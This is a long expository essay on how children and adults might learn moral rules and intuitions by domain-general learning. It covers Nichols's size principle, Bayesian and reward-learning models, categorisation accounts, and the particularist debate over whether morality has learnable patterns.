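Moral empiricists hold that a child can get from early social preferences to moral rules by domain-general learning. For a long time, nativists could fairly reply that nobody had explained how. Since about 2010, psychologists and philosophers have offered several explanations precise enough to test on volunteers or run on a computer. The explanations differ on whether the child learns rules, how much each person matters, or feelings about particular kinds of action.

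### Working out how far a rule goes

Adults rarely spell out a moral rule for a child. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) point out that when parents do give young children explicit moral instruction, it is usually "no!" or "don't!". The child learns that certain acts are wrong but has to work out how far the rule extends. People often settle on a narrow version. For instance, they think they should keep their own promises, but not that they must make everyone else keep theirs. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing, and hardly anyone teaches it to children.

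Nichols thinks children infer it by the size principle. By the same principle, a child who has heard "dog" used only for dalmatians suspects that the word means dalmatians. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the principle with dice. A friend owns dice with six to ten sides. She picks one, rolls it twelve times out of sight, and reports a number below six every time. Any of the dice could produce those rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do so as the ten-sided one, because each roll below six is 10/6 times as likely with the six-sided die and these ratios multiply over twelve rolls.

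Suppose a family has a rule about the dog getting into the street. On a narrow reading, the rule forbids four kinds of act: opening the gate, propping open the front door, lifting the dog over the fence and slipping off its lead. On a wide reading, it forbids eight kinds of behaviour, those four plus four ways of failing to keep the dog in, such as walking past a gate that somebody else left open. The daughter starts out thinking the wide reading is four times as likely, perhaps because her parents care about the dog. Over the next few months, they tell off one child or another five times, each time for one of the four acts the narrow rule forbids.

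If the parents' examples come at random from whatever the rule forbids, each example had a one in four chance of coming up under the narrow rule, and a one in eight chance under the wide one. Each therefore favours the narrow rule by two to one, and five of them favour it by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to one. Multiplying by the starting odds gives

1/4 × 32 = 8.

The odds are now eight to one for the narrow rule, a probability of about 0.89. The girl has changed her mind even though nobody told her the wide rule was wrong and every example she encountered was consistent with it.

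The calculation works only if the examples are drawn from the acts the rule forbids. Suppose instead that the children act for their own reasons, and the parents say whether each act is allowed. All five acts then have the same status under both readings, so the odds stay at four to one for the wide rule.

A less extreme problem is more realistic. Parents notice what children do much more easily than what they fail to do. Suppose parents hold the wide rule, but nine out of ten of their complaints are still about acts like opening the gate. Each such complaint would then favour the narrow rule by only ten to nine, and after five in a row the narrow rule's probability would be about 0.30. In support of Nichols, May mentions that recorded conversations suggest adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. But parents might talk like that whichever rule they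 held. The size principle would work here only if parents who wanted children to prevent harms said so often enough that their silence would be evidence against the wide rule.

Nichols, in *Rational rules* (2021), extends this kind of explanation to much of what nativists had taken as evidence for their view, such as the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. A boy might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or he might set off the fire alarm knowing that it will make her cry. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so a rule against intended harm is narrower than a rule against foreseen harm. If all the examples a child hears about are of intended harm, the size principle favours the narrower rule. The child could therefore learn part of the principle of double effect without inheriting it or hearing it stated.

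May objects that much everyday wrongdoing doesn't fit the narrow pattern. People often wrong each other through omissions or careless side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can answer that children do hear about such cases. A single "you forgot to feed the cat" is enough to rule out the interpretation that only actions count. This is a fair answer, but it makes Nichols's account depend on what adults actually say to children, as Mikhail's argument did.

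### What people infer from a few violations

Nichols and four colleagues published the first experiments on this in 2016. They showed people violations of an unfamiliar rule and then asked about new cases. When every training example showed somebody causing a certain outcome, participants readily extended the rule to other actions with other outcomes of the same sort, but they did not think that failing to prevent the outcome broke the rule. They thought so only when the training examples included a failure of that kind.

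That fits the size principle, but the participants learned faster than the principle alone seems to explain. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants needed only one example of someone intentionally causing the outcome to infer that the rule was about acts. In the story of the dog, one example shifts the odds by only two to one, so the girl would still have favoured the wide reading. The participants must therefore have already expected rules to be about what people do, an expectation that a nativist would say is innate.

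Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn from other rules to expect a new rule to forbid acts. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this kind of learning in 1955 using bags of marbles. Someone who opens several bags and finds that each holds marbles of a single colour will expect the next bag to hold a single colour too, so she can draw one marble from it and predict the rest. Her belief about bags in general is an "overhypothesis". If most of the rules that people meet forbid acts, they could form an overhypothesis that rules forbid acts, and one example would then be enough to learn a new rule.

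Ayars and Nichols tested this in three studies. In the first, some participants learned three rules that forbade producing an outcome, and others learned three that also forbade allowing it. Everyone then learned a new rule. Those who had learned the broader rules were more likely to think the new one also forbade allowing the outcome. In the second study, learning three of the broader rules had a greater effect than learning one. In the third, participants read about laws that punish people only for acts, or laws that punish them even for accidents. Those who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think an unrelated new rule covered accidents.

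These participants had lived with rules all their lives, yet a handful of new ones still changed what they expected the next rule to be like. This is good evidence that the expectation responds to experience, but it doesn't show that experience produced it, since an inborn expectation could also shift with evidence. If Ayars and Nichols are right, very young children should have a much weaker expectation than adults, and children in a household with many rules about preventing harm should have a different one.

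Partington and colleagues tested the size principle more directly by varying the size of the group that a rule might cover. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, divided into Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. Participants watched a video that identified four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking the rule. They then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too. Finding all four rule-breakers in one group would be unsurprising if that group made up 80% of the island. If it made up only 20%, this would be a striking coincidence unless the rule applied only to that group.

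Adults responded in the expected direction. When the four violations came from the small group, 28% applied the rule to the other group too, compared with 48% when the violations came from the large group. But these figures were far from those of an ideal learner who began with no preference between the two rules. With a group of 20%, each violation should favour the narrow rule by five to one, so four should favour it by 625 to one, and almost nobody should have applied the rule to everyone.

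| Share of the island in the group shown breaking the rule | Ideal learner applies rule to outsiders | Adults who did so | Starting odds for the wide rule that would explain the adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | about 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | about 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | about 2 to 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | about 2 to 1 |

Partington and colleagues conclude that people do reason in a Bayesian way, but start out favouring rules that apply to everyone. The last column, calculated from their figures using Bayes's rule, makes this doubtful. No single starting preference accounts for all four results, because people's answers changed with group size much less than the rule requires. A mixture of people who reason differently would fit better. Suppose 30% of adults assume that rules cover everyone, and the other 70% reason like the ideal learner. The four figures would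 then be 30%, 34%, 50% and 65%, which is close to the actual results. This explanation is after the fact, and others might fit as well. But it illustrates how the average answer can shift in the direction Bayes's rule predicts without describing how any one person thinks.

The same team tested 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds behaved roughly like the adults. They confined the rule to the group shown in the video on 33% of usable trials when that group was small, and on 18% when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds did so on 8% and 15%, showing no such sensitivity to group size, though there was some sign of it when children of all ages put the rule into their own words. The younger children mostly thought the rule applied to everybody, which counts against the popular idea that children are natural tribalists who assume each group has its own rules. The result is also a problem for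 the size principle, because Nichols wants to explain moral distinctions that children draw by the age of four or five, and here children of that age ignored the statistics.

Younger children also reach conclusions on hardly any evidence. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, an experiment published in *Psychological Science*, three-year-olds took an adult's action to be the correct way to behave, even though the adult had given no hint that it was. They then objected when someone else did it differently. Such children seem to start by assuming that rules are everywhere and bind everyone, and to learn the exceptions later.

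There are wider doubts about whether people are Bayesian learners at all. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson, 2017) describes the size principle as an extra assumption that theorists added to a general account of how people generalise, and considers its status as a law of thought far from settled. The psychologists Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis have complained that Bayesian modellers can usually find starting assumptions that fit people's behaviour. Defenders reply that they are describing which conclusions the evidence supports, and that the brain may reach roughly the same conclusions by a cruder method. That reply is reasonable, but it gives up some of the approach's original promise, because a cruder method will make errors that the formula doesn't predict.

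### When nobody has mentioned the case

However many rules a child learns, they won't cover most of what she might do. Mikhail's moral grammar handles such cases with the principle that whatever the rules do not forbid is allowed. Nichols thinks people can learn this principle too. He and Mikhail worked with two developmental psychologists to test the idea in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023). They told 80 adults about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice that contained only two rules. Half of the adults read that mice must not visit the red barn or the yellow barn. On a scale where 6 meant permissible, they rated a visit to the green barn 5.74 on average. The other half read that mice were allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and they rated a visit to the green barn 1.93 on average.

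So people apply different principles to different sets of rules, apparently because they assume that whoever wrote the rules was trying to be helpful. A helpful author would list the exceptions, which are the few things mice may do if nearly everything is forbidden, or the few they may not do if nearly everything is allowed. People make this assumption about teachers and texts in general, including menus and parking signs. The results from children are less consistent. Among 103 children aged four to six, the older ones who heard the prohibitions were more likely than the younger ones to say that the green barn was fine. But when the rules said that mice *have to* visit certain barns, the children drew the opposite conclusion from the adults about the other barns.

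In a 2016 blog post, *Learning social rules*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron reasonably asks what these experiments about barns, ribbons and the like have to do with morality. He agrees that someone who learns an arbitrary rule should not extend it beyond the examples. But moral rules are not supposed to be arbitrary, and a learner can ask what they are for. If the girl with the dog asks herself why her parents care about the gate, she will see that walking past it while it is open defeats their purpose as much as opening it would. Baron applies the same test to laws that let men vote but not women. Any purpose that would justify such a law seems as arbitrary as a distinction between people with odd and even birthdays.

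Baron's point limits Nichols's account without refuting it. People adopt many existing moral rules, including bad ones, and the size principle may help explain how, but it doesn't explain how anyone comes to see that a rule is bad. May makes a similar objection, citing attitudes to gay people in the United States, which changed within a few decades across age groups and religious denominations. These Americans changed their views without being given new examples of rule violations. Many of them discovered that a daughter or colleague they already loved was gay, and could not reconcile this with their beliefs.

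### Learning how much people count

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) treats moral learning as learning how to weigh one person's welfare against another's. A learner in this model has to work out what weights the people around her use, and then settle on her own.

In the model, a learner works out how much weight other people give to each person's welfare by watching what they choose. Suppose a girl often takes the train with her aunt. When the aunt gives up her seat, she loses 3 units of comfort and the person who sits down gains 5. She gives up her seat for the girl's cousin but keeps it when a stranger is standing. If she multiplies the other person's welfare by a weight and adds it to her own, the cousin's weight must be more than 3/5 and the stranger's less. The model uses Bayesian inference because one choice is weak evidence and people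 are inconsistent. It raises the probability of weights that would have made the aunt's choices likely, and further choices narrow them down.

The weights belong to general principles, such as giving priority to relatives or having some concern for everybody, rather than to particular people. The girl can therefore predict how her aunt will treat a niece whom neither of them has met. The model also pools evidence from different people and situations, so it can learn from a few ambiguous observations of each. The calculation is recursive, so one person's welfare can include another's. A father who cares about his son has some reason to care about the son's best friend, because the son does.

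Even after the girl works out that her aunt neglects strangers, she still has to set her own weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two ways learners do this. In "external alignment", a learner moves her weights towards those of the people she values, as a child does with her parents. In "internal alignment", she adjusts her weights to fit her own feelings about particular people. Suppose she has grown up thinking that people from the next town hardly matter, and then makes a close friend there. Her feelings give him much more weight than her principles do. She can reduce the mismatch by raising the weight she gives to people from that town in general.

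In simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, values tend to average out over the generations when learners only align with other people. If the adults around a child give outsiders weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, a child who averages them ends up at 0.3, and further averaging can never produce a weight above 0.6. Such a society cannot come to value people whom nobody valued before. When learners also use internal alignment, a few friendships can raise the weight they give a whole group, and values can change substantially within a few generations. This is close to May's description of what happened in American families.

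In real life, though, people can also deal with the mismatch by making an exception. The girl can decide that her friend isn't like the others from his town and keep her opinion of them. Bigots with one friend from the group they despise are common. It matters for moral progress whether friendship changes the principle or only creates an exception, and that depends on which categories a person uses to explain her own affections.

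The simulations show that a learner of this kind could acquire a moral outlook from scattered observations, provided that the people she observes choose by weighing welfare in this way. They can't show that people choose this way, and the trolley cases suggest that people don't only weigh welfare. Most people give different answers at the switch and on the footbridge, whereas someone who only weighed welfare, and had no special tie to anyone on the tracks, would give the same answer in both cases.

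### Learning from reward and punishment

In 2013 two psychologists, Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett, separately proposed that the difference comes from the way brains learn from reward. A simple reward learner keeps a running estimate of how well each action tends to turn out. After every attempt it corrects the estimate by a fraction of its surprise:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

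The part in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose a boy has no feelings about pushing people, so pushing has a value of 0. He pushes another child, who screams, and an adult shouts at him. The whole experience is worth −10. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of pushing falls to −2. After a second such experience it falls to −3.6, and after a third to about −4.9. The changes get smaller because the bad outcome surprises him less each time. Eventually pushing feels bad to him without his having to think about what will happen next.

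Psychologists call this model-free learning, because the learner stores a value for the action but no model of how the action leads to its results. A model-based learner plans using such a model. The two kinds of learning can produce different behavior. Rats that have pressed a lever for food for a very long time may keep pressing it even after experimenters have made the food disgusting to them. Rats with less training tend to stop, because they are still pressing the lever to get the food.

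On Cushman's account, both kinds of learning contribute to moral judgement. Model-based planning favours sacrificing one person to save five in both trolley cases. But people have had many bad experiences with shoving others and hardly any with railway switches. Their learned aversion to pushing usually outweighs the plan in the footbridge case, whereas they have little aversion to flipping the switch.

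Cushman and three colleagues had already found evidence for an aversion of this kind. They asked volunteers to perform pretend acts of violence, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer. The volunteers' blood vessels constricted more during these acts than when they watched somebody else do them or made a similar movement that didn't look violent. The volunteers knew that nobody would be hurt, so they seem to have been reacting to the action itself and not to any expected result.

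This explains the large gap between the switch and the footbridge better than Mikhail's rules do, but it struggles to explain the difference between the two loop cases. The agent turns the trolley in both, so the stored value of the action should be the same, yet more people permit it when the man's death is only a side effect. Crockett suggests that the reason may be that people tend to stop thinking through a plan when they come to something awful in it. If the man's death is a step towards saving the five, they meet it before they reach the good result and drop the plan, but if it is a side effect, they can follow the plan to its good end without coming across it. If she is right, a general habit of avoiding unpleasant thoughts explains part of what Mikhail attributes to the principle of double effect.

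There is also evidence that strong feelings aren't necessary. In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon (2006) removed most of the emotion from the two dilemmas by replacing the people on the track with teacups that a mother had told her children not to break. Participants still distinguished between the two cases, and Nichols and Mallon concluded that people were consulting a rule. A defender of reward learning could reply that throwing teacups also gets children into trouble. But nearly everything people think is wrong has gotten somebody into trouble, so this reply makes the theory rather too easy to defend.

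Nichols's more basic objection is that children don't need to discover moral rules the way a rat discovers which corner of the cage is electrified, because their parents can tell them. He remarks that only "a sadistic parent" would rely on reinforcement instead. May thinks this presents a false choice. Parents tell children not to lie, but they seldom list the exceptions. A child may learn about white lies partly by noticing that nobody punishes them and that she doesn't much mind being told one.

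People also seem to learn which way of making moral decisions to trust. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, link people's willingness to follow a rule rather than weigh costs and benefits to how their earlier choices turned out. If so, people's preference for rules may itself be learned, and they may keep revising it as adults.

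### How good are learned intuitions?

If moral intuitions come from experience, they should be about as reliable as that experience. Joshua Greene's 2017 paper *The Rat-a-gorical Imperative* draws pessimistic conclusions from this. Greene argues that intuitions need both good data and good training. Everyday life provides plenty of data about ordinary pushing, which nearly always does harm and hardly ever saves five people. People whose intuitions formed on those cases will also feel that the push on the footbridge is wrong, because those intuitions are insensitive to the five lives it would save. Training is a problem when communities disagree. If each community rewards its members for having the local reaction, everyone's intuitions grow stronger without becoming more accurate.

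Railton is more optimistic, because he thinks even a rat learns much more than habits. A rat that has explored a maze has a map of it in its brain, made up of cells that fire for particular places. When the rat rests, these cells fire again in sequences, as though it were running through the maze. The sequences concentrate on the parts it has visited least, run in directions it has never taken, and even begin to put together short cuts. When the rat comes to a fork, the cells fire in sequence along each path in turn. If it then chooses a path and doesn't hear the click of the food tray opening, the firing can trace the way back to the fork and down the other path, and the rat turns round.

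Railton proposes that people explore social situations in much the same way. They simulate what an action would lead to, and they use empathy to simulate what it would be like for each person affected. The map in the rat's brain includes a layout of the maze that doesn't depend on where the rat is. Similarly, he thinks, people form a view of an action's harms and benefits that doesn't depend on their own position in the situation. This would let a child disagree with her elders. If everyone around her approves of teasing a certain boy, she could still object because she can imagine what the teasing is like for him.

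On this view, an intuition about the footbridge case might reflect much knowledge that the person can't put into words. Planning to throw somebody off a bridge is strange, and a person quickly simulating the act might consider what sort of person would do it and how others would feel about having him around. Railton informally polls students on the trolley cases to explore whether their puzzling pattern of answers makes sense in this light. More formal experiments have since supported part of the idea. In 2016, Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Crockett found that people trust someone who refuses to sacrifice one person for five more than someone who would do it, even when their own money is at stake.

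The polls and the trust experiments don't refute Greene's point. People may well distrust somebody who pushes, and they may be wise to, but that distrust concerns ordinary life. The footbridge question is whether pushing is wrong when five lives are certainly at stake and there is no other way to save them. An intuition about whether someone would make a good neighbour doesn't answer that question. Railton can reply that such certainties never arise outside philosophers' examples, so a mind that ignores them is working properly. He and Greene could then agree about how people acquire the intuition and disagree only about how much weight it deserves in unusual cases.

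Simulation has its own weakness as an account of learning, because empathy is selective. People imagine the feelings of friends much more readily than those of strangers or enemies. Someone who misjudges an enemy's feelings may also never get the kind of feedback that a rat gets when it misjudges a short cut and runs into a wall.

### Sorting acts into kinds

Reward learning leaves open what counts as the same action. Hardly anybody has pushed a man off a bridge, so the bad feeling about doing so has to come from earlier pushes that resemble it. But children also push each other on swings, and parents push children out of the way of cars, so something has to determine which of these pushes the footbridge case is like.

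In *Moral Judgment as Categorization* (2022), Cillian McHugh and three colleagues proposed a theory centred on the idea that judging an act to be wrong is the same kind of process as judging a tomato to be a fruit. Some members of a category are better examples than others, and people accept them more quickly. A robin is a more obvious bird than a penguin, just as mugging is a more obvious wrong than tax avoidance. Categories also shift with context and purpose, so a tomato is a fruit to a botanist but not to somebody making dessert. And people often can't say why something belongs to a category, which would explain why most participants in the trolley survey could not justify the distinction they had drawn.

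This usefully challenges the assumption that anyone who makes consistent moral judgements must be applying a rule. It also suggests how moral judgement could become intuitive, since people who have sorted thousands of cases the same way no longer notice that they are sorting. But as a theory of learning, it has the same gap as Sterelny's suggestion that people judge by likeness. Both have to explain why people judge the two loop cases differently despite their similarity, yet condemn both mugging and tax fraud, which look nothing alike. Learners must be using some resemblances and ignoring others, and calling moral judgement categorisation doesn't explain how they find out which ones matter. Nichols and Cushman at least try to explain this, by appealing to the scope of a rule and the history of an action.

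### What the learner starts with

Each of these models builds something into the learner from the start, and a nativist may suspect that this includes innate moral knowledge. In the story of the dog, the girl had only two rules to choose between. But if she had been told off only on weekdays, the evidence would also fit a rule against opening the gate on weekdays, and the size principle would favour that rule because it is narrower. If every logically possible rule started out equally likely, the size principle would favour the rule that forbids only the acts she has already seen, and she would never generalise. Partington and colleagues take this point from research on word learning, and it means that a Bayesian learner has to favour some rules over others before seeing any evidence.

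One reply is that learners can build the candidate rules themselves. In *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) gave their model a few basic features and a logical grammar for combining them, so that it could construct rules instead of choosing from a list. In a system like this, simpler combinations can start out more likely. A rule about weekdays, which needs an extra clause, would then be favoured over the plain rule only if the evidence for it were strong. The model's predictions matched how people generalised in several standard experiments well. Those experiments were about ordinary categories, so no part of the model's grammar was designed for morality.

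The basic features, such as causing something, intending it and failing to prevent it, also need explaining. But like most of what Mikhail's derivation relies on, they could belong to a general understanding of action. Railton makes a similar point about language. Before an inborn language faculty could help a baby, she would have to pick out speech from other noise, divide it into units, and get some idea of what adults are trying to communicate. She manages this on equally thin evidence. Railton thinks that if general learning can take her that far, there is less reason to suppose that something specialised must then take over.

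Greene (2014), in *The rise of moral cognition*, reaches a similar conclusion from the study of adults. He compares morality to the category of vehicles. A motorcycle has more in common with a lawnmower than with a sailboat, but the motorcycle and the sailboat are both vehicles because people use them for transport. He suggests that moral thinking is likewise a collection of general abilities, such as learning from experience, imagining distant events and understanding other minds, grouped together because they help people cooperate. Greene admits that this falls short of a proof, which would require searching the whole mind to rule out a mechanism just for morality.

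So the objection is right that no learner begins with nothing, but most of what these models assume is not moral. The clearest exception is in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, which explicitly assumes that people have a built-in inclination to give other people's welfare some weight, so learners do not have to infer this. Moral learning in the model depends on this assumption, because the learner takes on the values of the people she values. A learner who began by valuing nobody could still watch her aunt on the train and work out exactly how much the aunt cares about each passenger, but she would have no reason to adopt her aunt's values.

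## Does morality have a pattern that can be learned from cases?

Bayesian learners, reward learners and people who judge by similarity all use old cases to guide them in new ones. None of them could learn morality if old cases were no guide to new ones, so particularism may seem to threaten all three. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, sets out the view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. He allows that there may be some moral principles but thinks good judgement doesn't need them, whereas philosophers called generalists think it does.

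If the principle against breaking promises is absolute, every act that breaks one is wrong, whatever else is true of it. If the principle is what Dancy calls contributory, breaking a promise always counts against an act, but other considerations may outweigh it. Few generalists defend a long list of absolute principles, because when two of them conflict, one must be abandoned. Dancy's case against contributory principles is more interesting.

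### A reason that changes sides

Dancy argues that a feature can count for an act in one setting, against it in another, and not at all in a third. He calls this the holism of reasons, and he thinks it holds for reasons of every sort. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The same appearance now supports a different belief, rather than being outweighed by other evidence. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in favour of it for someone protesting against that law. Wiping a man's brow is considerate, but that doesn't count in its favour if he is sweating from the effort of torturing somebody.

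Holism requires a feature's weight to change, which is easy to confuse with a verdict changing as more facts come in. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith 2000) describes someone who judges an act wrong when she hears that it broke a promise, right when she hears that it also saved a life, and wrong again when she hears that it caused many more deaths. Fixed weights can explain both changes of verdict. If breaking the promise counts for −1, saving the life for +10 and each death for −10, the total goes from −1 to +9, and then to −21 if three people die.

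For example, enjoying a harmless act, such as a walk, makes it better, but enjoying a cruel act, such as tormenting a cat, makes it worse. Let *p* be 1 if the person enjoys the act and 0 if not, and let *c* be 1 if the act is cruel and 0 if it is harmless.

| Act | *p* | *c* | What pleasure adds | Best fit with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, not enjoyed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, enjoyed | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
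| Cruel, not enjoyed | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Cruel, enjoyed | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

A learner who gives pleasure a fixed weight is stuck. The first two rows require a weight of +1 and the last two require −1. The best compromise, by the usual method of minimising squared errors, is a weight of zero. It misses every case by half a point, and it suggests that pleasure makes no difference when in fact it makes a difference to both kinds of act. But the following formula fits all four rows exactly:

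value = *p*(1 − 2*c*)

The bracket equals 1 for a harmless act and −1 for a cruel one, so cruelty reverses the sign of pleasure. (A fuller formula would also subtract something for cruelty itself, which is bad even when nobody enjoys it, but the point about pleasure would be the same.) Statisticians call a term that multiplies two features an interaction. A learner who assumes an interaction of the form value = *p*(*u* + *vc*) needs only two examples. The learner can work out that *u* is 1 from the enjoyed walk, and then that *v* is −2 from the enjoyed cruelty.

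So context-dependence rules out simple weighing but not learning. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever make a related point about principles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). Someone could hold that the only good thing is pleasure without malice. Pleasure would then count in some settings and not in others, as holists claim, but a short principle would still cover every case.

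Dancy replies that he sees no obvious end to the list of exceptions. A promise is a reason to act, unless the promised act is immoral, or unless somebody extracted the promise by threats, and so on. He also objects that the extra conditions aren't themselves reasons. The absence of threats is what he calls an enabling condition, which allows the promise to count as a reason but doesn't itself count in favour of keeping it.

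The formula for pleasure cannot express this distinction. Multiplied out, it is *p* − 2*pc*, and the second term is consistent with either cruelty spoiling pleasure or pleasure aggravating cruelty. A learner could therefore predict every verdict without knowing which feature was the reason for it. This matters for moral competence, which requires judging for the right reasons, but it doesn't make the verdicts harder to learn.

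Endless exceptions would make moral patterns harder to learn. Selim Berker argues that particularists need to defend both holism and the claim that no finite formula takes the reasons in a case and yields the verdict. He thinks this second claim undermines their position, because if there is no statable way in which reasons combine, it becomes unclear what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of an act.

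### Do cruel acts have anything in common?

John McDowell gave particularists a different argument. Consider a boy who mimics a classmate's stutter, a guest who pointedly doesn't laugh at a nervous host's joke, and a man who leaves a dog in a hot car because he can't be bothered to go back. We might call all three cruel. McDowell suggested that someone who didn't share our moral outlook might see no pattern in the acts we call cruel, and so be unable to predict which other acts we would call cruel. Philosophers call such a concept "shapeless" in non-moral terms.

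Ridge and McKeever's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates a weak version of this claim from a strong one. On the weak version, the meaning of "cruel" doesn't contain a non-moral definition, but a person could still study many cruel acts and discover what they have in common, just as people discovered what samples of water have in common without finding it in the meaning of the word. On the strong version, cruel acts have nothing non-moral in common to discover. Only the strong version would rule out learning from cases, and Ridge and McKeever point out that thinking about the concept of cruelty isn't enough to establish it. The natural test is to give an outsider a large number of labelled acts and see whether she can sort new ones.

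Whether she sees a pattern depends largely on how someone describes the acts to her. If she hears only about sounds and movements, mimicry, silence and a parked car have nothing in common. But if she knew what the people involved wanted, knew and felt, she would see a pattern fairly quickly, because in each case someone suffers and someone else wants them to or doesn't care. That description uses no moral words. A bully can be very good at spotting what will humiliate people, so noticing such things doesn't seem to require a decent moral outlook.

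McDowell can reasonably reply that a nurse who gives injections all day may stop noticing the children's tears, and that whether this is callous or merely professional looks like a moral question. So the non-moral pattern may leave some cases undecided, but that falls well short of showing that there is no pattern.

### The argument from new cases

Jackson, Pettit and Smith turned the fact that people do learn moral words into an argument against shapelessness. It runs roughly as follows.

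1. Two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If one lie is wrong and another is fine, something else about them must be different.
2. So somebody with unlimited time could list all the right acts in purely non-moral terms, even if the list never ended.
3. Either the acts on that list have something non-moral in common or they don't.
4. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to acts they have never come across.
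5. If the acts had nothing in common, the examples would give no clue about the next case, and people couldn't do this.
6. So the acts do have something in common, and learning the word means latching on to that pattern.

The first two steps support the argument's conclusion less than they seem to. Suppose acts differed in only three yes-or-no features. There would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of act, and 2⁸ = 256 ways of marking each kind as right or wrong. All 256 satisfy the first step, even the haphazard ones. A learner who had seen seven of the eight kinds would still have two possible markings left, one with the eighth kind marked right and one with it marked wrong. So the argument depends mainly on people's success with new cases.

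Particularists don't deny this success. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy argued against an earlier form of the charge, that learning from instances requires similarities only a generalist can accept. His encyclopedia entry compares a moral concept to the word "and", which often joins two statements but does something else in "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder", and "the smoke rose higher and higher". Dancy thinks these uses have no common core, but English speakers understand all of them.

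Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about games. Chess and football both have a winner, football and catch both use a ball, and people play both catch and patience to pass the time, but it's hard to find anything that all games share. Past examples still help people recognise a new game.

This makes the fifth step the weakest. Acts can share no single feature and still resemble each other in overlapping ways that a learner can use. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that overlapping resemblances are also a pattern. That would save the argument but make its conclusion much more modest, because such a pattern might be too complicated for anyone to state as a principle. So although the argument gives a good reason to think that moral words are learnable, it offers only weak support for the existence of moral principles.

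Another particularist answer is that cruel acts have their cruelty in common, and a well-brought-up person simply sees it. But she has to see it by way of non-moral facts. In the story about the promise, each change of verdict followed a new fact of this kind. If her judgement responds reliably to such facts, something in them must be guiding it. Simply seeing that an act is cruel doesn't rule out rules either, since, as Ridge and McKeever observe, people can also "just see" that a sentence is ungrammatical.

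A better objection is that the fourth step concerns how people use moral words. A pattern in their usage might not match what is actually right, and it might not extend to unfamiliar cases. People who agree about hitting and stealing may well disagree about selecting embryos. Some philosophers accept this limit and treat moral wisdom as a skill that covers a wide range of cases but can fail in entirely new ones.

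### How many cases would it take?

Dancy admits that the objection about learning from experience is the hardest to answer of the standard objections about rationality. His example is a teenager who doesn't think tact matters, sees on one occasion that it does, and is then more tactful in general. A generalist can say that the teenager has extracted a principle. Dancy says that the experience has taught the teenager what to look out for. Tact mattered on that occasion, so it might well matter on another, though it doesn't have to.

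If past cases make some verdicts more likely in new ones, a statistical learner has a regularity to learn, even if those verdicts aren't guaranteed. In *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*, Nate Jackson complains that Dancy says little about how people acquire their moral sensitivity. The complaint seems fair, since "experience informs judgement" is true on nearly any theory of learning.

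The harder problem for both sides is how much there is to learn. Suppose twenty yes-or-no features could matter morally. A learner who simply adds up the weights of the features has to learn twenty weights. If any two features can interact, there are another 190 terms to learn, and if any three can, another 1,140. If every combination could have its own moral effect, there would be over a million to learn, and a child couldn't see an example of each. So people can learn a holistic morality from a few cases only if most of the possible interactions don't occur, or if learners start out favouring simple patterns and happen to be right.

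Some particularists accept that pain is bad by default, meaning that its badness needs no further explanation but any exception does. Margaret Little and Mark Lance go further and treat generalisations such as "lying is wrong" as true under normal conditions, which allows for exceptions such as a game in which deceiving each other is part of the fun. A child could then begin with a few defaults and add exceptions only as she came across them, so she would need far fewer examples. This account would also bring particularism fairly close to the view that children learn rules and then their exceptions.

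How many interactions human moral judgement involves is a factual question, and philosophers' examples can't settle it. Philosophers choose these cases to show that a feature *can* count for an action in one case and against it in another, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

### Knowing without rules

Before particularism had a name, Aristotle wrote that generalisations in ethics hold only for the most part, and that judgement about particular cases "depends on perception". He thought young people may lack practical wisdom because it comes from familiarity with particular cases, which takes years. On this view, moral competence is a sensitivity that nobody can write down as a code. McDowell takes up the idea, saying that a person knows what to do by seeing situations in a distinctive way rather than by applying universal principles.

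Stenseke (2021) argues in *Artificial virtuous agents* that a system made of rule-bound parts need not be rule-bound as a whole. This answers the objection that computers could never acquire this kind of competence because they follow rules and virtuous people don't. A single brain cell is rule-bound, since it either fires or doesn't, but the person whose brain it is can be tactful. An artificial neural network likewise consists of units doing simple arithmetic, but its overall behaviour need not follow any rule that a programmer could have written. Networks learn to recognise faces, for example, although nobody can say exactly how to tell one face from another.

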